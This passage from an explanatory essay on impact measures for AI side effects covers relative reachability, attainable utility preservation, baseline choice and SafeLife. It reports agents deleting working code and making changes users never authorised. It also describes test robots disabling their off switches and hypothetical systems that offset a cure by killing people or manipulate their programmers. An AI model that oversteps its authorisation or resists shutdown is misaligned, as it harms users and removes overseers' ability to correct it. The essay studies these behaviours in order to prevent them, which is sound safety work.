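Judged by its outcome, the fault made no difference to how long the town lasted. Kahane's account of importance would give the same result if we apply it to what actually happened. But judged ex ante, the expected loss from the fault was 200,000 years of life, 2,000 times the loss from the cancers. The importance of the repair depends on what we take the status quo to be, which users of the framework have to decide for themselves.

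The formulas also require the ex ante version. If the gas had escaped at once, T would have been zero, and calculating contingency would have meant dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that it can help to treat the probability that a feature exists as a separate factor. The town's expected value is then 10,000 units a year × 200 years × 0.9, and the fault changes only the probability. They note that people often see significant value in small changes to the probability that civilisation survives this millennium.

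One reason the ex ante figure matters even after everyone is safe is that the factory may have more nights like this. If it had ten, each with the same odds, the town would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. Someone who judged each night by its outcome would find nothing to report until the gas escaped.

The near miss can also have ordinary effects, as when frightened families move away. Bowen makes a similar point about a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. If she finds out, she may be afraid and buy a lock for her door. These harms come from learning about the risk, so they can't explain why the risk mattered before she knew.

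### Does anyone know what the factory will do in the long run?

MacAskill and colleagues want, in principle, to include all of an event's later effects. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that counting all later effects makes it impossible to know whether an act has good consequences overall. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, in an apparent act of mercy, spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler.

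Ordinary acts can have such effects too. If the factory changes its shift times, some couples will conceive on a different day and have different children. Those children will affect whom others meet and marry, and after a few centuries the town may be full of people who would not otherwise have existed. Any of them could do good or harm far greater than the harm of ten cancers.

A common reply is that these unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Installing the filter might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving it out, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. Suppose the factory's long-run effects are equally likely to add or remove 10,000 years of life. After subtracting the 100 years lost to the cancers, the total will be either +9,900 or −10,100. The emissions then have a 50 per cent chance of doing more good than harm, but their expected value is still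 −100.

Lenman objected that treating possibilities as equally likely can give inconsistent answers, depending on how we divide them up. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that treating them this way is reasonable when our evidence is symmetrical, as it is when all we know is that different children will be born. But her reply applies only to what is best given our evidence. We still have no idea whether, in the fact-relative sense, the owner should have installed the filter.

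Greaves thinks the harder cases are those in which we can foresee some long-run effects but can't weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. One of her examples is charity to prevent malaria, which may affect the size of the population in ways that could be good or bad. The factory might be a similar case if it makes cheap solar panels and also draws young people away from farming. We would have reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no obvious symmetry makes them cancel.

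Suppose the evidence supports any probability between 49 and 51 per cent that the long-run effects are good. Their expected value could then be anything from −200 to +200 years. With the cancers included, the total ranges from −300 to +100 years, so we can't tell whether the factory is good or bad even in expectation. Finding out exactly how many cancers the chemical causes wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty is about the long-run effects.

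## How is impact measured for an AI system?

Suppose the factory's owner puts an AI system in charge and tells it to make as many solar panels as possible. The owner had to weigh the cancers against the price of a filter, but the system has no reason to, because its goal is only to make panels. If going without the filter produces one more panel a year, the system will do so. Researchers call unintended changes, such as these cancers, side effects.

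*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out that a system could meet the goal of filtering spam by shutting down the whole internet, or the goal of curing someone's cancer by killing her. Designers could forbid the system to kill or imprison anyone, but the list of prohibitions gets longer as the system becomes more powerful and can affect more things. They could also correct the goal whenever they notice a mistake, but *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) observes that this comes too late if the system has already done something irreversible, such as breaking expensive equipment.

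AI systems already have side effects. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) includes a report of a coding assistant that deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that didn't work. Other side effects are easier to miss. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that would add the contents of one file to another, but wouldn't add them again if run twice. The AI agent met this condition by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change.

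The agents that Chen and colleagues tested completed 95 per cent of their tasks on average, but they completed only 37 per cent without causing the harm in question. These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because every task in the test had already led another agent to cause harm.

### A reward minus a penalty

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes things. Designers subtract the score from the reward for the task:

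Total reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) uses a vase and an omelette to illustrate how a robot can weigh a penalty for side effects against its reward. Suppose a robot receives 50 points for crossing a room and loses 1 for each step. It would lose 10 points for breaking a vase in its path but only 2 for the extra steps around it, so it walks around. If the robot instead receives 50 points for making an omelette and loses 10 for breaking the eggs, it breaks them because the reward exceeds the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would have ruled out the omelette, no matter how much someone wanted it.

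Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward but not the impact penalty, because a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty. For example, a system rewarded for making paperclips might accept an enormous impact if it could make enough of them.

Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility has the same form. So does the formula in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which subtracts a weighted rate of harm from the outcome. But calculating harm requires knowing what is good for the affected party, and impact measures are for situations in which designers can't fully specify this.

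The baseline for measuring an AI system's impact is usually what would have happened if the system had done nothing, though choosing a baseline is itself a problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers on side effects use the baseline to constrain what a system changes, not to judge how well it performs. They disagree more about how to measure deviation from the baseline.

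### Distance between world states

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with the AI system turned on to the world in which it never came on. They describe each world by a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

R = max |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

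where v is a combination of values for all the variables, P is the system's own estimate of the probabilities, and the maximum is over all combinations.

Suppose there are only two variables, each of which can be high or low. With the system off, the four combinations each have a probability of 0.25. If turning the system on changes the probabilities to 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the penalty is 0.01. If the system takes control and raises the probability of one combination to 0.97, the penalty is 0.72.

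A measure that compares probabilities doesn't penalise the system for effects the system couldn't have predicted. In one example, an AI system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast had a large effect, but the system had no reason to think that apricots would favour either candidate, so the penalty is small. This ex ante measure treats the unforeseeable effects of the factory's shift times in the same way.

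The variables don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with millions or billions of them, a system couldn't gain great power without disturbing some. However, taking only the largest difference in probability can miss a large change that is spread over many combinations of values. If the system moves the world from one set of a million equally likely combinations to a completely different set of a million, no probability changes by more than one in a million. Adding up all the differences would detect this change.

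A more basic difficulty is deciding which changes are large. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses a system that finds it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human is trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that designers have to choose variables based on what people care about. The measure then still depends on human goals, as Meneghin's simplified descriptions of the world did.

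Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring impact directly in terms of goals. A system would count as low-impact if knowing whether it is on made little difference to the expected value of any utility function in a large set. They separately propose counting a system as low-impact if nobody could later tell whether it had ever run.

### Losing access to states

Krakovna and colleagues measure what a system can no longer bring about, instead of how far the world has moved. They define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

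Reach(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ under any policy

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99, a state eleven steps away scores about 0.90, and a state the system can never reach scores 0. If γ is 1, the score is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

The simplest penalty is 1 − Reach(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. But this gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next 99. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states:

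d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(0, Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x))

The sum runs over all n possible states x. The max means that only losses count.

Imagine a room where only three vases can change, and each is either intact or broken for good. The room has eight possible states, and γ is 1.

| Vases broken | States the robot can still reach | Simple penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
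| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

Relative reachability gives the robot a reason to stop after breaking one vase, but each further vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first makes half of the possible states unreachable, while breaking the last adds almost nothing to the penalty.

This happens because the formula gives all states equal weight, whether or not they matter. The measure could therefore also heavily penalise jumbling Turner's unreachable stars. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value being able to reach, and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. This would again make the measure depend on goals.

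The calculation also requires a lot of computation because it considers every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version isn't practical for anything more complex than a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares.

### What the system could still achieve

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner starts from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, and generalizes this to define impact as any change in that ability. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves enough energy for many other things, whereas turning the planet into paperclips would not.

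Attainable utility preservation applies this idea to an AI system. Designers give the system some auxiliary goals in addition to its task, and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them. In the version by Turner and two co-authors in *Conservative Agency*, the formulas are

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Total reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

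Here, s is the current state, a is an action, ∅ is doing nothing, R is the task reward, and λ is the weight. Qᵢ is how well the system could do on auxiliary goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

Suppose a factory robot can speed up its work by taking parts from an idle machine. It has three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Value if it does nothing | Value if it takes the parts | Size of the change |
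|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping the floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Making tools with the machine | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Building shelves | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 23 | 7 |

The penalty is 7, or 7/24 (about 0.29) after scaling. The scaled penalty stays the same if the designers express all the values in different units. For example, if every value were ten times as large, it would be 70/240. But if only the values for shelves were ten times as large, it would be 34/78, or about 0.44, so the designers still have to decide how much each goal counts.

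The robot never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, and they needn't include what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal often goes together with the ability to achieve others. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine with every goal that requires something it could have made. An action that damages the designers' true goal is therefore likely to affect some of the auxiliary goals too, even if they are random.

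The penalty should therefore detect what Turner calls objective impact better than value impact, which affects only a few goals. The penalty also measures the system's own abilities, so, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, the futures it protects are the system's own options.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of this measure. The two penalties are essentially the same if there is one auxiliary goal for reaching each state and only losses count.

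### Why do gains count?

The penalty of 7/24 for taking the parts includes the robot's improved ability to build shelves, which may seem odd. If only losses counted, the penalty would be 4/24. If gains could cancel losses, it would be only 1/24, even though the machine would be just as damaged.

Turner and colleagues count gains mainly because people need to be able to correct the system. Suppose the owner is about to switch the robot off. If the robot does nothing, it has only a moment left, and each auxiliary goal is worth 1. If it disables the switch, the goals are worth 10, 8 and 6. No goal loses value, so disabling the switch would have no penalty if only losses counted. Counting gains makes the penalty 9 + 7 + 5 = 21, or 7 after scaling, which is 24 times the penalty for taking the parts. Naiff and Goel add that counting gains discourages a system from accumulating power or improving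 itself.

But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can discourage changes people want. A robot that repairs a machine would be penalised for making the machine usable again. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) avoids this problem by defining a penalty only for negative effects. However, such a penalty can't discourage a system from disabling its off switch if doing so only improves the system's prospects.

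### How heavy should the penalty be?

Suppose taking parts from the machine gives the robot a task reward of 1. Fetching parts from a storeroom instead is slower and gives a reward of 0.8, but it changes the auxiliary values only to 10, 7 and 7, for a scaled penalty of 2/24. Doing nothing gives no reward and no penalty.

| Weight λ | Take parts from the machine | Fetch parts from the storeroom | Do nothing | Best choice |
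|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0 | Take them |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0 | Fetch them |
| 10 | −1.92 | −0.03 | 0 | Do nothing |

The robot takes the machine apart if λ is below 0.96, uses the storeroom if λ is between 0.96 and 9.6, and does nothing if λ is higher. Turner and colleagues suggest interpreting λ as roughly how likely the designers think they are to have got the task reward wrong.

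Designers who don't know the right weight could start with a very high one and lower it until the robot does something useful. This works when the storeroom is available, because fetching parts is the first thing the robot does. But if the storeroom is empty, the robot goes straight from doing nothing to taking the machine apart when λ falls below about 3.4. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower the weight a million times without any effect, and that the next step could lead directly to dangerous behaviour.

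They also doubt that a low-impact system can always be useful. Even the news that it had done something might influence economic policy or the development of AI. One of their solutions exempts the system's intended output from the penalty, but that output could then be dangerous.

Another solution uses two systems to aim a laser at an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. A single low-impact system wouldn't do this, because saving the Earth is a large impact. So one system calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each evaluates its output only for the case where the other is off. In that case the laser would miss whatever coordinate the system gave, so giving the right one has little impact. Since both systems are on, the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if either system can detect that the other is running.

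### The SafeLife experiment

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in certain places or removing red ones. The grid also contains green cells, which don't affect the task reward.

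The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of each game differ from how they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The score is zero if the agent never disturbs the green cells, and disturbing a pattern typically adds about 4.

The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which no person chose. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of the game. They then trained a neural network to compress each image into a single number, and used this number as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do on that goal and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, as the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

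For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with the same standard learning algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty. For each of the four tasks, they generally ran the training five times on each of four sets of eight randomly generated levels.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells around | Lower | 63% |
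| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, though by very different amounts, and on one task it also reduced the reward. Surprisingly, the agent with the penalty sometimes earned more reward. Turner and colleagues speculate that the penalty may also have helped it learn the task.

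They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent trained with this penalty had fewer side effects than the one with the auxiliary goal on two tasks, removing red cells and creating grey cells among many green ones. But it earned less reward on all four tasks, and when yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned none. The comparison is somewhat biased in this agent's favour, because it was penalised for nearly the same thing that the side-effect score measures.

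Other tests used different settings on the easiest task. Raising the final weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it eventually stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers because more goals had meant fewer side effects in their earlier gridworlds. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels, but they remained lower than without the penalty even when every game used a new level.

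The experiment showed that the method could work in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, without anyone telling the agent to protect green cells. But SafeLife has a clear "do nothing" action and a screen that shows what is nearby. The penalty also affects only what the agent learns to do, so the agent can still cause damage while learning.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work returns to reversibility. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is an estimate of how reversible an action is, and sometimes also returns the agent to its previous state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this and several other methods in simulations where mistakes became progressively harder to undo. With every method, agents increasingly got trapped in states they couldn't leave, while agents that were reset after each attempt kept learning. Penalising irreversible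 actions is of little use if the agent can't recognise them beforehand.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of evaluators and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent works.

Designers can also penalise specific harms. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favours, some of which damage the work of a team that isn't present. A penalty for this damage reduced the rate of harm in the riskier cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

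Another approach is to ask whether the user authorised a change instead of how large it was. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. If the user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, that counts as a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

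This test needs no distance measure or auxiliary goals, but it doesn't measure how much an unauthorised change matters. An unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation, just like an email to the wrong client. Requiring confirmation reduced violations by 52 to 71 per cent in three of the models, but their task success rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

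## What should an AI system's action be compared with?

A restaurant switches on a cleaning robot at nine. At ten a diner eats a dish of sushi, and at eleven the robot moves a chair. It is now noon, and the penalty for the robot's next action depends on how the room afterwards differs from a baseline. Designers have mostly used three:

| Baseline | What the robot compares the room with | Sushi | Chair |
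|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room as it was at nine | Uneaten | In its old place |
| Inaction | The room as it would be if the robot had done nothing since nine | Eaten | In its old place |
| Stepwise inaction | The room as it would be if the robot skipped only its next action | Eaten | Moved |

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world suits people's goals. For the starting state, the assumption is that people have already arranged things as they want them. For inaction, it is that processes already under way will lead to what people want. For stepwise inaction, it is that people keep adjusting to whatever the robot does.

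All three baselines rely on the robot's own forecasts. The robot could keep a photograph of the room at nine, but it would still have to predict where its next action leads. For the inaction baseline, it also has to predict what would have happened over the three hours if it had done nothing. Naiff and Goel point out that the system uses its imperfect model of the world to calculate both the baseline and the distance from it, which gives the system an incentive to distort that model. If the robot comes to predict, wrongly, that a glass would have fallen off the table anyway, it receives no penalty for knocking the glass off.

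### Blocking the diner

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a robot in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person. The belt moves one square each time the robot acts, and the person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

Robots with a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish when the baseline was the starting state. Researchers call this behaviour interference. Once someone has eaten the sushi, nobody can reach a state that contains it, and the penalty for this loss is the same whoever ate it. With either inaction baseline, the robot left the dish alone, because the diner would have eaten the sushi if the robot had done nothing.

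A cruder penalty, for making the starting state unreachable, didn't cause interference even with the starting state as the baseline. But this was only because the moving belt made that state unreachable whatever the robot did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

### Putting the vase back

In another of their simulations, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The robot earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. Under the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the robot to take the vase off, collect the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

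Suppose the vase would have broken at step 6 of a 20-step game without the robot's intervention, and the robot loses 1 point for each step from then on that the vase is intact. If the robot keeps the vase safe, it loses 15 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 9, it loses only 3. Some versions of the penalty avoided this incentive by counting only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the robot had no penalty to reduce by putting it back.

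Offsetting could be much worse outside a simulation. *Low impact*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical system that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure. The system might also manipulate its programmers into doing whatever they would have done if it had ignored the task.

### Leaving the door open

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the robot receives no further penalty for keeping it safe.

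But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it is about to hit the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing from then on, so the robot is never penalized for the breakage. The usual solution is to compare two forecasts, one in which the robot drops the vase and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot is penalized when it lets go.

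This still leaves a problem, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, illustrate with a trip to a shop. A robot has to open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose breaking the vase has a penalty of 10 and closing the door costs 1 point in lost time:

| Baseline | Open the door and leave it open | Open the door and close it |
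|---|---|---|
| Inaction | −10 | −1 |
| Stepwise inaction, with forecasts | −10 | −11, plus a penalty for saving the vase |

With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes it will do nothing afterwards. A broken vase is then the default outcome, and closing the door only makes the score worse. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name) gives a more alarming example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps moving at the same speed unless it acts. If there is a pedestrian at a red light ahead, the car receives a penalty for accelerating but then has no incentive to brake.

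Closing the door and breaking the rescued vase are both offsetting, since the robot undoes an effect of its own action. But the vase's survival was the purpose of the task, while the open door was only a means of getting to the shop. Krakovna and her co-authors recommend the inaction baseline, which gives the robot a reason to close the door. To protect the vase, they recommend changing the task reward so that the robot earns points for as long as the vase is safe, instead of once for moving it.

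*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the robot ignore side effects of finishing the task. Many tasks have no clear end. And a robot that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task instead. The robot would be allowed to undo its other effects, but not to interfere with anything that follows from achieving the goal. This would rule out killing people after curing cancer, because the lower death rate follows from the cure. But Arbital describes a system that paints cars pink with tiny machines that go on copying themselves. Their spread also follows from the cars being painted, so the rule would seem to forbid the system from stopping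 it. A causal graph alone doesn't show that people want the lower death rate but not the spread of the machines.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in 2019 in five small gridworlds. Each checks for one kind of bad behaviour:

- Options: the robot pushes a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out.
- Damage: it bumps into a person who is walking back and forth.
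- Correction: it disables its off switch.
- Offset: it rescues a vase and then puts it back on the belt.
- Interference: it stops a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The robot earned 1 point for its task. The researchers subtracted 2 points from its performance score for the bad behaviour, but the robot did not observe this deduction. The robot's attainable utility penalty used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, none of which described the side effects.

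| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction, with forecasts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction, without forecasts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
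| Relative reachability, with inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The robot with no penalty passed Offset and Interference because it had no reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet. So a penalty with a badly chosen baseline can create problems that a robot without a penalty doesn't have.

The game Correction shows how much the forecasts matter. Its off switch ends the game unless the robot disables it within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the robot stays on, with the discount factor of 0.996 that the researchers used. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, only 1 less, because the robot can still disable the switch at the next step. The difference grows to 250 if the forecast continues until an inactive robot has shut down.

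The stepwise baseline with forecasts passed every test, but none of the five worlds contained anything like the open door. The robots that made forecasts also had perfect models of their worlds. Some results depended on details of the setup. The starting-state version failed Correction here, but in Krakovna and colleagues' tests with a similar off switch, every version with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone.

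The 2020 paper with the door example tested a different method, which rewards a robot for remaining able to do possible future tasks. In the sushi restaurant, the robot took the dish in every game without a baseline and in none with an inaction baseline. When the researchers estimated the rewards with a neural network, as a larger world would require, the robot interfered 0.64 times per game without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The baseline made no difference in four other worlds, where nothing changed unless the robot acted.

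Interference may also help explain why, in SafeLife, the agent with the starting-state penalty usually earned nothing when yellow cells appeared at random. But that penalty measured distance differently from the other penalties, so the baseline may not be the only reason.

### What if the default is a matter of chance?

In the gridworlds, doing nothing always led to the same outcome. Krakovna and colleagues also consider a room where a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. They want the robot not to interfere with the visitor on days when the vase would fall, and not to disturb the vase on other days. The robot has to compare its action with what would have happened that day, not on an average day. A simulation can do this by rerunning with the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it outside a simulation.

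Lindner and colleagues suggest the opposite approach of comparing probabilities, as one of Armstrong and Levinstein's penalties does. They worry about chaotic systems such as the weather. Any movement by a robot eventually changes which days are rainy, so every action seems to have an enormous impact if the outcome is compared with one particular future. There may then be no penalty weight that both lets the robot act and stops it from doing real damage. Comparing the probability of rain with and without the robot removes this problem, since moving around a room doesn't make rain more likely.

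However, different events can produce the same probability. Suppose the robot keeps every visitor away from the vase but breaks it itself on one day in ten. The vase is exactly as likely to break as before, so comparing the probabilities would show no impact. The comparison between the two medical treatments with the same survival rate also depended on whether it was made before or after averaging. For robots, it may be best to average over the weather but not over what people do, though someone would have to decide which differences matter.

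### When doing nothing causes a blackout

Doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for a cleaning robot because nothing terrible happens when it stops. Lindner and colleagues point out that something terrible can happen when a system driving a car on a motorway does nothing. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, because the car may already have been moving when the system took over from a human driver. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, a car with a stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats.

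Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on a power grid that serves a million homes. Ten years ago, engineers did this by hand and could have kept doing so without the system. They have since retired, and the region now has electric heating and a hospital that treats some of its patients at home. If the system stops, the grid loses power within minutes.

Suppose we measure impact by the number of homes with power. With a stepwise baseline, the comparison is with the blackout:

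| What the system does | Homes with power | All changes from the blackout | Losses compared with the blackout | Losses compared with normal service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Cuts off 50,000 homes to make its job easier | 950,000 | 950,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Balances the grid as usual | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

If all changes count, normal service has the largest penalty, and cutting off 50,000 homes reduces the penalty. If only losses count, the system can cut off anyone without a penalty. Comparing actions with normal service instead ranks them sensibly.

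The other two baselines don't fit either. Comparing the grid with its state ten years ago would count every new solar farm as a change. Comparing it with a grid that never had the system means imagining ten years in which the engineers kept their jobs and trained successors. This second comparison could also give the system a reason to undo its own effects, such as the spread of electric heating. Naiff and Goel warn that undoing old changes may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on them.

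Stopping was harmless in the system's first week because the engineers were still there, but it would now be a disaster because people have come to rely on the system. The neutral baseline therefore depends on what others expect of the system and how they have arranged their lives around it. Anyone using the worse-than-nothing account of harm must similarly decide whether a system that stops has done nothing to the people it served.

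Designers might resist this conclusion for reasons Vika gives in a reply to a commenter. She writes that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects that the system didn't cause, and specifying what should happen usually requires human input about each environment. This default baseline works for the diner's sushi, but for the grid, the default is a blackout that the system would cause by stopping.

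### Building a safe default

Another solution is to compare the action with a simple routine instead of with doing nothing. For a car, the routine might be following the road. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy that represents what normally happens and comparing the system's actions with that. Lindner and colleagues say that experts can sometimes design a safe routine, but that this takes time and isn't always possible.

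More recently, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported on a paper about AI in the economy that recommends investing in AI systems that "revert to safe baseline policies" when people can no longer check what they are doing. For the grid, someone would first have to build such a policy, for instance by installing a basic controller that takes over when the main system stops. Doing nothing would then keep the power on, so a stepwise baseline would give normal service almost no penalty.

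But the backup has to differ enough from the main system. Arbital describes two AI systems with the same task, each of which would take over if the other stopped. Each can calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, because the other would have done the same thing. If both would cut off the 50,000 homes, neither receives a penalty for doing it. This is the preemption problem from the philosophy of harm, and the backup corresponds to the cannonball. Using a basic controller that can only keep every home connected as the backup avoids this problem.

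The forecasts also need a sensible assumption about what the system does after its first step. To repair a line, the grid system may have to disconnect it and then send power another way. If the forecast assumes that the system does nothing after disconnecting the line, even a careful repair looks like an outage. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the jumper plan the landing. They suggest that the forecast could assume the system follows its current policy instead. However, if the system plans to do damage later, that plan has to be compared with something harmless, or the damage will look normal.

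### Comparing with what people expect

One proposal from the discussion of Turner's posts is to compare an agent's action with what people expected it to do. For example, if you compare the other drivers on a motorway staying awake with all of them suddenly falling asleep, they have a huge impact on you. They also have an impact compared with none of them ever leaving home, because you would then have the road to yourself. But you expected them to drive normally, so under this proposal normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who falls asleep has a large one.

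The proposal was meant to predict what people would call impactful, not to prevent catastrophes. Still, it gives the right answer for the grid, where people expect normal service. It also resembles the default utility by which withholding golf clubs from a caddy who could count on them was a harm. The main practical difficulty is finding out what people expect. They may disagree, and one person may half expect an outage during a storm and still be surprised when it comes.

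Expectations can also be wrong. Suppose the control room expects the system to send 500 megawatts along a certain line, not knowing that the line is about to fail. If the baseline is the action people expected, the system receives a penalty for using another line but none for using the failing line and causing an outage. If the baseline is the outcome they expected, that everyone has power, the system receives no penalty for using another line. Expected outcomes are therefore a better baseline here than expected actions.

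Expecting too much of the system is less dangerous than expecting too little. If residents think no storm could ever interrupt their power, the system will be penalized for an outage it couldn't prevent. This needn't affect its choices, because the penalty is the same whatever it does. But if the system has cut a district's power every evening for a year, the residents will expect it to do so again tonight. The outage then counts as having no impact, just as a beating counted as no harm when the baseline was what the slave had learned to expect.

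A system that can influence expectations doesn't need a year to change them, since it could announce at noon that the district will lose power at six. A designer could prevent this by using the expectations people had before the system said or did anything. But if the system has been running for ten years, those expectations would leave out everything people have since come to rely on, and the reason for using expectations was to account for what people rely on.

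Updating the baseline only when people agree to a change would be safer. The grid's operator could sign a service agreement that allows two hours of outages a year and requires a month's notice before the system shuts down. The system couldn't then lower the standard by making outages routine, although it might still try to influence whoever negotiates the next agreement. The recent test of AI agents on office tasks used a similar baseline, a list of the changes each user had authorised.

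An action can be compared with what an agreement entitles people to expect instead of what they predict, but the agreement may still entitle some of them to too little. If it allows a power outage after a month's notice, a factory has time to rent a generator, but a patient who depends on an electric ventilator at home and can't afford a generator could die.

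## Whose goals should an impact measure protect?

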